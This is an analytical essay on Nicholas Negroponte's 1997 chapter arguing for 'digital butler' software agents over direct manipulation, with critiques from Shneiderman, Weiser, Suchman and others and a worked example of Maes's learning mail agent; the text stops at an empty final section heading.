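# Nicholas Negroponte's essay "Agents: From Direct Manipulation to Delegation" (1997)

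## Direct manipulation and Negroponte's case for delegation before 1997

*Agents: From Direct Manipulation to Delegation* (1997) is a ten-page chapter by Nicholas Negroponte, an architect by training who founded and directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When it came out, most personal computers worked by direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects in quick, small, reversible steps and see the effects at once. Delegation means giving a task to someone or something else without specifying each step. Negroponte thought people should instead delegate to software that knows them, and he had been working towards that view since the late 1960s.

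### Direct manipulation

Suppose someone wants to file a letter. On a computer that takes typed commands, they have to know the command that moves a file, the exact names of the letter and the folder, and the order to type them in. A mistake produces an error message or, worse, puts the letter in the wrong place. On a computer with a graphical desktop, they use the mouse to drag a small picture of the letter onto a picture of a folder, and when they let go, the letter disappears into the folder. If it was the wrong folder, they open it and drag the letter out again.

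Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, named this way of working "direct manipulation". In an early abstract, *Direct manipulation* (1981), he promised novices powerful facilities without a complex syntax or a long list of commands to learn. His fuller definition, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, has three parts. The objects and actions that matter stay in view, the user points at things or presses labelled buttons instead of typing instructions, and each operation is rapid, incremental and reversible, with an effect the user can see immediately. Dragging the letter meets all three conditions.

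Users of command-driven systems had to learn a great deal. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, showed about 3,000 people in San Francisco a system with on-screen pointing, linked text and live collaboration with a colleague 45 miles away. Alan Kay was in the audience, and later led the group at Xerox that developed the overlapping windows of the modern desktop. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), a conversation for *The Machine that Changed the World*, Kay recalled that Engelbart's users were computer experts willing to memorise hundreds of commands. He compared the system to a violin, which is wonderful for anyone prepared to become a violinist.

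Direct manipulation removed most of that apprenticeship. According to Shneiderman, newcomers usually learn the basics by watching someone else, occasional users remember what they learned, and people feel less anxious because they can easily undo what they have done. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) attributed part of the feeling of directness to a short distance between what the user intends and what the machine offers. With the letter there is almost no distance, because the user wants to put it inside something and does so with a gesture of putting it there.

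The letter example makes direct manipulation look good, though. The person filing the letter has to be at the machine, know where the letter is, and do the filing. These requirements don't matter for one letter, but they begin to matter when there are several thousand, or when a letter arrives while its recipient is asleep.

### Software agents and where the idea came from

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf and can act without a command for each step. The idea is older than the graphical desktop. In a 1984 article for *Scientific American*, Kay credited it to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, in the mid-1950s, and credited the word "agent" to Oliver Selfridge a few years later, when both men were at MIT. In the television interview, Kay said McCarthy expected that networks would one day put all human knowledge within reach,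 and that people would need an entity, perhaps less clever than themselves, that was "an expert in finding things". McCarthy called it the "advice-taker" because people would give it advice. Kay was speaking some thirty years later, and his account probably simplifies the history. McCarthy's own paper on the advice taker, *Programs with Common Sense*, was mainly about how a program could reason from what people told it, and its worked example was a trip to the airport.

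By the mid-1990s researchers had running prototypes of agents. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) described the University of Washington's Internet Softbot, which they compared to a hotel concierge. A user could ask it for all of a particular researcher's technical reports that were not already on the local computer, without specifying where to find them or how to get them. The Softbot would locate the researcher's machine, connect to see which reports existed, and check which ones the user already had before planning the transfers.

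Etzioni and Weld set a condition that applies to delegation in general: it is useful only if stating the request is easier than doing the job. The Softbot's task meets this condition, but moving a single letter does not, since dragging it takes less time than describing it. However, the prototype usually needed restarting within a few days, and commercial products were far simpler. According to *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article in *Scientific American*, the agents then on sale barely deserved the name. They typically followed rules the user had written, such as sorting incoming mail by sender or subject.

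Designers of graphical interfaces also knew that another style might come. The Xerox Star of 1981 was the first commercial computer with a desktop of icons, and a retrospective on it includes a short piece by Johnson and Roberts, *Direct manipulation*, that calls natural-language interfaces "inherently indirect". Johnson and Roberts left open which way users would prefer to think about their computers, but Negroponte had by then decided in favor of delegation.

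### Negroponte's machines that learn their user

Negroponte came to the question of delegation through architecture. In his 1969 article *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*, he granted that computers were "formidable clerks" that could take over dull, repetitive design work. He thought this was not enough, because most computer-aided design only helped architects do faster what they already did, and their existing methods were not working. Architects could not handle very large problems, which were too complex, and they ignored small ones, which were too particular to each client. He argued that a machine would be relevant only if it could learn.

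The machine described in the article would sit in an architect's office and work around the clock for that one person, telephoning a larger "parent" machine for extra computing power and reference material. It would learn rules of thumb by talking with the architect, store its responses to recurring problems (parking, lifts, plumbing), and turn the most common responses into habits. A reward mechanism would favour whatever pleased the architect, and a forgetting mechanism would gradually remove outdated knowledge. Later writers would call much of this a user model, meaning what an agent has recorded or learned about its user and uses to predict what that user wants.

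Negroponte warned that the reward mechanism could teach a machine to please and turn it into the "bootlicker of bad design". He therefore wanted the machine to observe the designer's goals as well as the results, and to gather its own information so that it could challenge what it was told. He proposed giving it vision, building on work that began with Selfridge's pattern-recognising program Pandemonium. In one planned experiment, the machine would look at ten block models that solved ten simple problems, then produce its own solution to an eleventh. Negroponte conceded that this would make the machine more of a mannerist than a student.

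The book that followed, *The Architecture Machine* (Negroponte, 1970), developed the scheme into a partnership so close that designer and machine would reach ideas neither could have had alone. Negroponte had built a design program, URBAN5, in 1967 to try out such a dialogue. *Misfits and architecture machines*, an essay on this period of his work, reports that he judged the program a failure because it could not adapt and its conversation was too primitive. His group went on to build a more elaborate system with a camera on wheels, a robot arm and sketching tablets, but the equipment proved much easier to build than a machine that could use it attentively. By the mid-1970s, he wrote, the hardware had advanced beyond his own predictions, while the group was still "begging the major issues" of how architecture and intelligence work.

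### The 1989 forecast and "Hospital Corners"

Negroponte's group had also explored interfaces much like the ones he later attacked. In the newspaper profile *He's the man they call the digital Nostradamus*, Grossman credits the group with "spatial data management", a scheme similar to the graphical desktop, and with demonstrating speech-driven interfaces as early as 1979. A decade later, Negroponte was telling audiences that the desktop was becoming obsolete.

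Tebbutt (1989) reported one such talk for the magazine *MacUser* in *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*. Negroponte forecast that a theatrical metaphor would replace the desktop within ten years, brought about by speech, animation and "a society of intelligent agents" inside the machine. The computer would hold a cast of secretaries, butlers and drivers waiting for work. These agents would have to know their user well. Negroponte compared this to a husband who winks at his wife across a restaurant table and gets a smile back. Each recalls paragraphs of information because they already share so much. Similarly, a good secretary asked for the letter from "that Spencer fellow at Imperial" comes back with the one from Professor Spence.

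Negroponte made the argument at Siggraph '89, a computer graphics conference in Boston, where the audience had reason to dislike it. Tech Monitor reported him as saying that the desktop metaphor "doesn't work" and starts to fail with any quantity of data. He predicted that by 2000, finding a document would be like calling a secretary on the speakerphone, except that the computer would fetch it. He also made the case in a five-page article, *An iconoclastic view beyond the desktop metaphor* (1989).

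The date was wrong, as computers sold in 1999 still opened onto a desktop with folders, and people still used a mouse to navigate it. Habit was part of the reason. MIT Technology Review quotes Dan Russell of IBM's Almaden Research Center, whose team looked for people who did not understand file folders and found none. Russell thought this made it hard to change what people expect of a computer. The complaint about quantity has held up better than the timetable, since it depends only on how much people store.

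Negroponte's essay "Hospital Corners" appeared in 1990 in *The Art of Human-Computer Interface Design*, a collection edited by Brenda Laurel. The title refers to the tight diagonal folds of a properly made bed. In the passage that Etzioni and Weld quote, Negroponte says he can make his bed but would much rather leave it to someone else, and has "little interest in the direct manipulation of my bedsheets". He feels the same about managing computer files, routing his telecommunications and filtering mail and news, and is ready to hand these tasks to agents he trusts while he gets on with other things.

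This argument is based on tedium. Etzioni and Weld pair it with a passage in which Kay argues that nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks, so people will have to manage agents that search for them. Kay's argument is based on scale, which is a reason to delegate even an enjoyable task if it is too big to do by hand, whereas tedium is a reason to delegate even a small task if somebody competent will take it.

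The bed is a weak comparison because of that proviso. Making a bed requires almost no knowledge of the person who sleeps in it, whereas filtering someone's mail requires a good deal. A badly made bed is also obvious, while the worst filtering mistake, discarding a message that mattered, leaves no visible sign. "Hospital Corners" makes delegation attractive, but in the quoted passage Negroponte assumes that the agents are already trusted. His aim had also changed since 1969, when he described the architecture machine as a partner that would argue with its designer and dismissed relief from drudgery as too small an ambition. The agents in "Hospital Corners" do only drudgery.

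Negroponte continued the theme in the column he wrote for *Wired* magazine from 1993 and in *Being Digital* (1995), which Grossman describes as largely reworked columns. In the book, he argued that the future of interface design lay in agents that know their users' quirks. The column and book immediately preceded the 1997 chapter, which shares some of their wording. By this time, Negroponte was more a public forecaster than a builder of systems. Grossman notes that his work at the Media Lab involved neither research nor hands-on project management.

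### The Bradshaw volume

Bradshaw (1997), *Software agents*, contains eighteen contributed chapters and an introduction by Bradshaw. It has three parts: agents and the user's experience, agents for learning and intelligent assistance, and how agents communicate, collaborate and move between machines. Negroponte's chapter, on pages 57 to 66, is in the part on the user's experience. Some of the chapters around it are sceptical of agents. In the preceding chapter, *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Donald Norman expects the main difficulties to be social, not technical. The chapters after Negroponte's include Laurel on agents as characters, Thomas Erickson on designing agents "as if people mattered", and then Shneiderman (1997), *Direct manipulation versus agents*, which argues for direct manipulation. The next part includes an article first published in 1994 by Pattie Maes, a colleague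 of Negroponte's at the Media Lab who was building agents that learn.

Bradshaw's introduction supplies something that "Hospital Corners" lacks, a list of what direct manipulation does badly. It names six limits, given here with everyday examples:

- Large search spaces defeat browsing. A person can pick out one letter among forty icons by eye, but not among forty thousand.
- Actions happen only in response to the user's immediate input. Nobody can drag a file at three in the morning without getting up.
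- Basic actions do not combine easily into larger ones. Someone who copies the same total from a spreadsheet into a letter every Monday goes through all the steps every Monday.
- Interfaces are rigid. The consistency that makes simple tasks easy to learn is a handicap in complex ones: "delete" works the same way on a scratch note and on the only copy of a contract.
- Developers organise software by function and not by the user's task. Planning one trip means moving between a calendar, a mail program and a spreadsheet, none of which holds the trip as a whole.
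- Behaviour does not improve with use. A program may offer the wrong folder for an invoice on the hundredth occasion just as it did on the first.

Not all of these limits call for an agent. As Shneiderman points out, word processors of the time could already record and replay a sequence of commands, and scheduling software could run a job at a set hour. Those tools partly met the need to combine actions and to act in the user's absence, without guessing at anyone's intentions. Rigidity and the failure to improve most strongly support Negroponte's position, because software can overcome them only by taking account of the individual user.

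## What the 1997 chapter argues

In the 1997 chapter, Negroponte argues for what he calls digital butlers. A digital butler is an interface agent, meaning software that deals with the computer or network on a person's behalf. Its distinguishing feature is its knowledge of the user's habits, acquaintances and wishes.

The chapter and *Being Digital* describe the butler in the same words. Bradshaw's introduction quotes the chapter's main passage, which calls "a well-trained English butler" the best metaphor for a human-computer interface. Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine's *The Butler Did It* (1995) had already reprinted the same sentences from pages 150 and 151 of *Being Digital*. The chapter's example of an estate agent, who builds a model of a client from a succession of houses that suit the client more or less well, is on page 155 of the book, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions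 Database, a collection of 1990s forecasts about the internet. Chapter 12 of the book, published in Spanish as *El mundo digital*, covers butlers, news filters, sisters-in-law and decentralisation in the same order as Bradshaw's summary of the 1997 chapter.

The argument has five steps:

1. People need fewer and better-chosen bits (units of digital information), not more of them.
2. Choosing well takes knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the person.
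3. Knowledge of the person comes from long acquaintance.
4. Interfaces built on that knowledge will differ from person to person, so nobody will need to find one design for everyone.
5. The intelligence will come from many cooperating agents, not from one central mind.

### Fewer and better-chosen bits

In Bradshaw's summary, agents are meant to filter bodies of information too large for anyone to digest and present what is relevant. Negroponte wrote more bluntly that "we want fewer bits, not more" in a 1994 *Wired* column excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database.

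The book supports this with a calculation about television. A viewer who spends three seconds on each of 1,000 channels needs 50 minutes to get through them all, and by then many of the programmes are over. Negroponte adds that *TV Guide*, a listings magazine, reportedly made more profit than the four big American networks combined.

Negroponte's solution is a personalised news summary. In the column, an interface agent reads every newspaper and follows every broadcast on the planet, then writes a summary for one reader. In the book, the summary becomes a newspaper printed for one reader, which mixes headlines with minor stories about people the reader will meet tomorrow and places the reader has just visited. Negroponte guesses in the column that on a workday morning readers would rather pay $10 for ten such pages than $1 for a hundred ordinary ones.

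The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for personal selection is weaker. *TV Guide* did not tailor its listings to each subscriber, so its profits are evidence that people will pay for a guide, but not that the guide has to be personalized. The $10 newspaper is a guess, and in the book Negroponte says it depends on readers being confident that they are getting the right selection. They would struggle to check that, as they would with filtered mail.

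Negroponte also recognises that people do not always want a filter. The book describes a reader who wants to come across unexpected subjects on a rainy Sunday afternoon, a pleasure that an overzealous agent would spoil. Negroponte therefore imagines a knob, like a volume control, for adjusting the level of personalisation, and a slider that runs from the political left to the right. Users would move both by hand and see the result, so his example of delegation includes some direct manipulation.

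### The digital sister-in-law

Negroponte writes in the book that when he wants to see a film, he asks his sister-in-law instead of consulting the newspaper. She is an expert on both films and him, and he concludes that people need a "digital sister-in-law". Bradshaw uses the same phrase for the chapter's agents, which are meant to combine knowledge of information services with intimate knowledge of the person they act for.

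Suppose a critic reviews a new three-hour war film. The critic knows the director's earlier work, can judge the acting, and warns that the middle hour drags. Every reader gets the same review and has to work out whether that will bother them. Negroponte's sister-in-law may know less about the director, but she knows that he flew in from Tokyo that morning and will be asleep by the second hour. She also knows that he liked the last war film mainly because a friend had worked on it, and that the person going with him can't stand war films, so she recommends a comedy instead.

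Software that replaced her would need a catalogue of films with their length, genre, cast and reviews, which is the easy part. It would also need a record of which films he had seen and what he thought of them. A record of tickets bought would not be enough, since people buy tickets for films they turn out to hate. The software would need his travel plans and the tastes of whoever was going with him. It would have to separate reasons that will apply again (he falls asleep after long flights) from one-off reasons (the friend's involvement). It would also have to note whether he took its advice and was glad he did. To pick films as well as she does, an agent would have to keep records that are mostly about its user's life rather than about films.

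Negroponte argues in the book that knowledge of the person matters more than cleverness. If a secretary fell ill, he says, it would not help for the temping agency to send Albert Einstein, who would know nothing about the boss. This is a fair point about offices, but Negroponte assumes that whoever has the knowledge will use it for the person's benefit. The sister-in-law gains nothing from his choice of film, but the travel agents and estate agents he mentions alongside her often earn commission, and an estate agent who learns how much a client will really pay could use that knowledge to help the seller.

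### Learning through long acquaintance

Bradshaw reports that Negroponte thought whatever replaced the desktop would need agents that had come to know a person over a long time, through many shared experiences. According to the book, a questionnaire or a fixed profile is not enough, because agents "must learn and develop over time, like human friends and assistants".

The estate agent is a good illustration. A client asks for three bedrooms and a garden, but dislikes the first house because of the traffic and the second because it is dark. By the sixth visit, the agent knows things that the client never wrote on the form and perhaps could not have written. However, the client has lost an afternoon to each unsuitable house. A new interface agent would waste its user's time in a similar way, and it would perform worst in the first weeks, when the user had least reason to trust it. Past reactions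 can also mislead. A client who has just had twins may no longer want the kind of house that the six visits suggested.

In the book, Negroponte admits that this is easier said than done, and that researchers had only recently begun working with computer models that learn from people. He blames the field of artificial intelligence, which he says turned to marketable products around 1975 and neglected the basic questions of learning. He cites Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who complained that computers could handle airline reservations but lacked the common sense of a three- or four-year-old. According to Bradshaw, the 1997 chapter likewise calls for reopening those basic questions.

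The case for delegation depended on research that had not yet succeeded. Negroponte's evidence that delegation would work came from examples of human assistance. Even the intelligent pager he boasts about in the book relied on a human assistant, who was the only person with its number and decided which messages to send on.

### A different interface for each person

In Bradshaw's summary, designers would no longer look for the best interface for everyone, because each person's interface would depend more on what their own agents had learned than on general research into human factors. "Yours will be different from mine", Negroponte wrote. He thought an interface's appearance mattered far less than its intelligence, and predicted that one of the most common interfaces would be a small hole or two in plastic or metal, with a microphone behind it.

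This would address the rigidity that Bradshaw lists among the limits of direct manipulation, but users would find it harder to learn from each other. Newcomers to a graphical desktop can learn by watching somebody else because the other person's folders behave like their own. If two people say the same words into a microphone and get different results, neither can teach the other much. Users would also find it hard to change agents, since each new one would have to learn about them from scratch. Negroponte assumes that a close fit between agent and user is worth more than a shared way of working. That seems more likely to be true for someone who works alone than for someone who shares a computer or often needs help with it.

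### Many agents instead of one

The chapter describes intelligence as decentralised. In Bradshaw's summary, independent agents can produce coherent behaviour by responding to shared influences in their environment, with nobody in charge. The book credits the idea to Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the collective behaviour of many specialised, interconnected parts. Negroponte expects a collection of programs and appliances, each fairly good at one thing and very good at communicating with the others. Agents would send out other agents to gather information, as a sheriff sends out a posse.

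The book's evidence includes a demonstration by Mitchel Resnick, who studied decentralised systems at MIT. He asked about 1,200 people in an auditorium to clap in unison, and they did so in less than two seconds without a conductor. Negroponte also argues that decentralised structures last longer. In *Being is Believing*, a review of the book, Herrington quotes him on their "resilience and likelihood of survival".

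Clapping is an easy case, though, because everyone in the room wanted the same thing and could hear how close they were to it. A person's agents would sometimes have to settle a conflict, such as when the cheapest flight leaves during a dentist's appointment. Negroponte says the calendar agent would consult the travel agent, and he concedes that operating without central permission might be a poor way to run airline reservations.

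Decentralisation is also hard to reconcile with the film example. The sister-in-law is useful because all her knowledge of him is in one place. If a calendar program, a mail program and a film program each hold part of that knowledge, they can match her only by sharing it. The more freely they share it, the more they resemble a single agent that holds all of it.

### What the butler does

The butler in the quoted passage answers the telephone, recognises the callers, and disturbs his employer only when appropriate. Timing is his hardest skill, because he has to weigh the importance of the call against whatever it would interrupt. Elsewhere in the book, Negroponte describes a secretary who puts through a call from the boss's six-year-old daughter while a chief executive waits. A general ranking of callers by status would not produce that decision.

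According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, the butler "may even tell a white lie on your behalf", presumably by telling a caller that his employer is out. The lie doesn't harm the employer, but it could harm the caller, depending on why they rang, which the butler may not know. A user would also want to be sure that an agent able to mislead callers would never mislead the user.

Negroponte grants that people who know the butler have a considerable advantage over strangers, and comments, "That is just fine." It is fine for friends, but an unknown caller may be a hospital. Negroponte liked email partly because it let him answer people whose messages would never have got past a company's secretaries and switchboard, and a digital butler would bring that barrier back.

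The book's butler passage follows an anecdote about a dinner in Japan in 1980. Negroponte and Jerome Wiesner, who were setting up the Media Lab together, hoped to get money from Nobutaka Shikanai, the head of a media company. Wiesner talked at length about the sculptor Alexander Calder while a secretary translated. Shikanai said "Ohhhh", which the secretary translated as a long reply about how impressed he was and what he had recently bought. Negroponte decided that a personal computer should be as good as that secretary, able to expand and compress messages because it knew its user so well. But he and Wiesner could not tell which parts of the reply were Shikanai's, and a user whose agent answers for them may not know what it has added.

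Few people can afford a butler or a secretary, and Negroponte saw agents as a way to give more people that kind of help. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attributed to him and Maes the argument that agents would be a social equaliser. Lanier replied that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter, not more network tools. He also doubted that agents would empower anyone better off, since a program seems autonomous only as long as its user chooses not to look inside it.

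### Weiser's objection and Negroponte's reply

Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought a butler was the wrong model for a computer. In October 1992 he gave a talk after one by Negroponte, and in his slides he quoted an unnamed person who wanted a computer like a "long-standing English butler". Weiser (1992), in *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, argued that the most powerful technologies go unnoticed. A car contains 20 or 30 electric motors that drivers never think about. He wanted "ubiquitous computing", in which hundreds of small computers blend into a person's surroundings and nobody has to give them orders.

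Weiser illustrated the difference with an aircraft cockpit. An agent would behave like a co-pilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Ubiquitous computing would give the pilot a constant background sense of the surrounding airspace, so that flying into another plane would be as unlikely as walking into a wall. Weiser also doubted that people know what they want. He thought they muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice, which is a problem for an agent that predicts from habit. In his January 1994 essay *The World is not a Desktop*, he wrote that a computer he must talk to, command or have a relationship with is "too much the center of attention".

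Negroponte replied to Weiser, without naming him, in chapter 17 of *Being Digital*, "Digital Fables and Foibles", in the online edition from OBS. He describes rooms that sense when someone has sat down to eat or gone to sleep. The phone does not ring in an empty house. If the owner is home and the digital butler decides to connect the call, the nearest doorknob says, "Excuse me, madam". He wrote that ubiquitous computing and interface agents are "one and the same", though some people present them as opposites.

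They are compatible, which is a weaker claim. A phone needs only a sensor to stay silent in an empty house, while deciding which calls deserve an interruption takes something like an agent. A house could have both. But a talking doorknob is hard not to notice, and Weiser objected to having to deal with an assistant at all.

The disagreement was narrower than either man suggested. In a list of possible problems with his own approach, Weiser's slides concede that a good butler is also invisible, and that an agent is the better model for "information filtering and controlling access to me". Those are the jobs of the personalised news summary and the butler on the telephone. Weiser's cockpit depends on the pilot being present, and a background display cannot sort a person's mail while they are asleep.

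### Software pictured as a servant

Weiser also distrusted the butler as a social ideal. In his slides, he warned of an obsessive fascination with "the perfect, all-powerful, slave" and advised care "when appealing to ancient prejudice". He thought commanding was a poor way to lead people and saw no reason to model computer use on it.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who began studying interfaces at the same Xerox centre in the early 1980s, raised a problem with this kind of language in an essay on the website of IFIP WG 8.2, an academic group that studies information systems and organisations. She described how the founders of artificial intelligence took words for human behaviour, such as "recognition" and "learning", and applied them to computation, which she called one of the field's most consequential early moves. She was writing about the field as a whole, not Negroponte, but the butler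 passage depends on the same borrowing. A butler "recognizes" callers because he remembers them, and he is discreet because he understands what would embarrass his employer. The same verb is used for a program that matches telephone numbers against a list, although the program doesn't remember callers or understand embarrassment.

Brown and Duguid argue in *The Social Life of Information* that giving programs human job titles makes the gap between programs and people look smaller than it is. Their chapter on agents opens with Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist and, according to folklore, persuaded many people to confide in it. Negroponte's readers may similarly credit a digital butler with a human butler's judgement before anyone has built one.

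### Whether the butler could testify

Negroponte himself raised the most serious worry about digital butlers in his *Wired* columns. In 1994 he wrote that people are comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their television, pocket or car, but rightly less comfortable with one out in the network. He added that enough butlers and maids had testified against former employers to show that "our most trusted agents, by definition, know the most about us". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the passage.

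Negroponte returned to the subject in a 1995 column, "Double Agents", which is excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He wrote that each card payment, supermarket checkout and postal delivery adds to a computer model of the customer, and asked readers whether this bothered them. He proposed dividing the work between two kinds of agent. One would stay at home, on the wrist or in the pocket, and could be more or less sealed. It would listen to everything broadcasters sent out and keep what its user wanted, so nobody outside would learn what that was. The other would carry messages across the network and would have to be tamper-proof so that nobody could kidnap it. He expected courts to agonise one day over whether agents could testify against their users. He also suggested that agents could tell sellers anonymously what their users were looking for.

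*Being Digital* has much less on privacy, only half a sentence according to a 1995 Christian Science Monitor review, *Life Is About More Than 'Being Digital'*. Bradshaw's summary of the 1997 chapter does not mention the problem. The closest thing to an answer in the argument shared by the book and the chapter is decentralisation, since Negroponte thought a collection of modest programs was likelier than one "omniscient Orwellian character". That would limit the information any single agent held only if the agents did not share it, and he wanted them to be very good at communicating with one another.

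The sealed agent from the columns is a better answer, at least for news. It could choose a film without telling anyone, but it would have to contact somebody to book the seats. Sealing also protects the user only from eavesdroppers. A court could still order the user to hand over the agent, which would then be in the same position as the butlers and maids who worked inside the house and later testified.

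## Shneiderman's objections and Maes's learning agents

Negroponte worried about what a digital butler might reveal. Ben Shneiderman, writing a few chapters later in the Bradshaw volume, doubted that anyone should want one. Pattie Maes wanted agents, but more modest ones than Negroponte's, and had built several.

### Shneiderman's four objections

Shneiderman's chapter makes four objections to treating computers as intelligent agents. He had already made them in a January 1993 column for *IEEE Software*.

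Shneiderman's first objection is that the idea limits designers' imagination. He wanted "much greater ambition than to make a computer behave like an intelligent butler", since computers already helped people do things no human had ever done, such as view several thousand documents at once.

His second objection is that users lose predictability and control. They want to know what an action will do, repeat it when it works and undo it when it doesn't. If software adapts by itself, they have to stop and find out what has changed. In his 1997 conference paper, Shneiderman added that it helps if the software asks permission before each change, but this still interrupts people's work. He saw much discussion of user models and little evidence that they worked.

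Shneiderman's third objection concerns responsibility. He collected newspaper headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry" as examples of blaming the machine instead of its operators. He expected more of this if designers convinced people that computers were intelligent. His fourth objection is that machines are not people. He thought a computer had no more intelligence than a wooden pencil, and that anyone who treats machines as human may come to treat other people as machines.

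Three of these objections are mostly about how designers describe and present software. The first and fourth, and much of the third, would not apply to a mail filter presented as a filter, with no name or face. The second still would, so it is the one that builders of agents have to answer.

The chapter also divides the idea of an agent into six elements. Shneiderman considered three of them harmful: a human-like appearance, behaviour that adapts to the user, and the acceptance of vaguely stated goals. He thought the other three were useful but could be achieved by other means: giving users just what they need, working when they are not working, and working in places where they are not present. Scheduling software, for example, can work while its user sleeps. But it is hard to keep "just what you need" while rejecting adaptation, because people need different things and would have to tell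 the software what they need each time unless it learned.

### Searching by eye

Shneiderman preferred to let people see everything and narrow it down themselves. He demonstrated this in two public debates with Maes in 1997, excerpted in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year from left to right and by popularity from bottom to top. Users dragged a slider to remove films that were too long, or pressed a button to see only dramas. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. The display updated within 100 milliseconds of each action, so users immediately saw the effect.

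The FilmFinder could filter out a three-hour war film in a second, but only if the user thought to move the length slider. Negroponte's sister-in-law would have considered the film's length for him without being asked.

A second demonstration makes a stronger case for looking at the data. A version of the same software plotted 4,700 young offenders from the files of Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many more cases than expected were over the limit. The display also showed some yellow lines, which Shneiderman's team took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found cases from drug busts, all from one county on one day with the same charge of possessing narcotics.

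Shneiderman argued that nobody could easily program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. A program could have searched for cases with the same date and charge, but the display was useful because the team did not know to look for them. The display also depended on tidy records, with the age, date and charge already in separate fields. Maes replied that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers might spend a couple of hours a week on the World Wide Web, which was neither organised nor stable.

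They disagreed less about talking to computers. Shneiderman said natural-language interaction had not been a success. Products that let people type questions or commands in ordinary English, such as Symantec's Q&A and Lotus HAL, were gone, while direct manipulation had survived. He also did not believe speech would become a generally usable tool, partly because speaking takes up short-term memory that people need for solving problems, while pointing interferes less. He did think speech could be useful to disabled users and people whose hands or eyes were busy.

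Maes agreed with much of this. She had not used speech in her research, mainly because the systems often could not handle her accent. She wanted it only for situations like driving, or as a supplement to pointing. So neither of them gave much support to Negroponte's forecast of a microphone behind a small hole in the plastic.

### How Maes's agents learn

Negroponte had left open how software would get to know its user. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) credited him and Alan Kay with the idea of delegating tasks to agents in the interface, then tried to solve the problem Negroponte had left open. They rejected two existing approaches. In the first, users wrote rules for an agent, but they had to notice where an agent could help, express the rules in an abstract language and revise them whenever their habits changed. In the second, programmers built in knowledge of the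 task and the user. This took a huge amount of work, and the built-in knowledge could not adapt to the individual. Maes and Kozierok instead gave an agent very little knowledge and had it learn from what the user did.

Their mail agent records each situation together with the user's action. A situation is a list of features, such as the sender, the recipients, words in the subject line, and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from the stored situations. Features that have reliably accompanied a particular action count for more. If the user files everything from one sender in the same folder, for example, the sender's name gets a high weight.

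The agent then looks at the closest few situations, say five. For each action, it adds up 1/distance, so that closer matches count for more, and it predicts the action with the highest total. Suppose a message arrives from a mailing list and the five closest stored messages are these:

| Stored message | User's action | Distance | 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filed in the list's folder | 0.20 | 5.00 |
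| B | Filed in the list's folder | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| C | Filed in the list's folder | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| D | Filed in the list's folder | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| E | Deleted | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Filing scores 13.5 and deleting scores 1.25, so the agent predicts filing. It works out its confidence separately:

confidence = [1 − (distance to closest match ÷ number of matches) ÷ (distance to closest non-match ÷ number of non-matches)] × share of the five that are close enough to count

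A match is a stored message that the user handled in the predicted way. If all five messages are close enough to count, the calculation is [1 − (0.2 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 1)] × 5/5, or about 0.94.

The user sets two confidence thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and keeps a record the user can inspect. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, it would file this message by itself.

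The user might instead have filed only three of the five messages, the closest at a distance of 0.3, and kept the other two for a reply, the closest at 0.6. Confidence would then fall to 0.67, enough for the agent to suggest an action but not to take it. In its first week, the agent might have only two messages close enough to count, one at a distance of 0.2 that the user filed and one at 0.8 that the user deleted. Confidence would be 0.3, and the agent would do nothing.

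Users can set a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, such as deleting. They can also correct the agent, or train it through direct manipulation by creating a made-up message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to the right folder.

This design addresses much of Shneiderman's second objection. The agent can justify a suggestion by showing earlier messages that the user handled in the same way, and the user can watch it make suggestions for weeks before letting it act. Maes and Kozierok cited his warning that people given a complete, highly capable agent from the start would feel they had lost control. They did not remove the problem entirely, because as examples accumulate, the agent may file a message on Friday when on Monday it would only have suggested doing so. The confidence figure is also not a probability, so 0.94 does not mean that the agent will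 be right 94 times out of 100.

Maes and Kozierok gave two conditions for when a learning agent is worthwhile. Users must do a lot of repetitive work, or there will be no pattern to learn. Their patterns must also differ from person to person, because otherwise programmers could do better by building in the common pattern. Filing mail meets both conditions, but deciding whether to put a hospital's call through during dinner fails the first, since for most people it hardly ever happens.

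In an early test, Maes and Kozierok ran seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in nearly all the wrong ones. However, the users were simulated, and tests with real people had only just started. Maes and Kozierok expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning.

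Maes's group applied the approach to several tasks. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) describes Maxims, which recommended what to do with each email, and NewT, which looked for articles in online discussion groups. HOMR recommended music using the preferences of people with similar tastes, a technique called collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering shortens the slow start because new users benefit from what others have already told the system. It also departs from Negroponte's picture of an agent that learns by getting to know one person over a long time.

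### The 1997 debates

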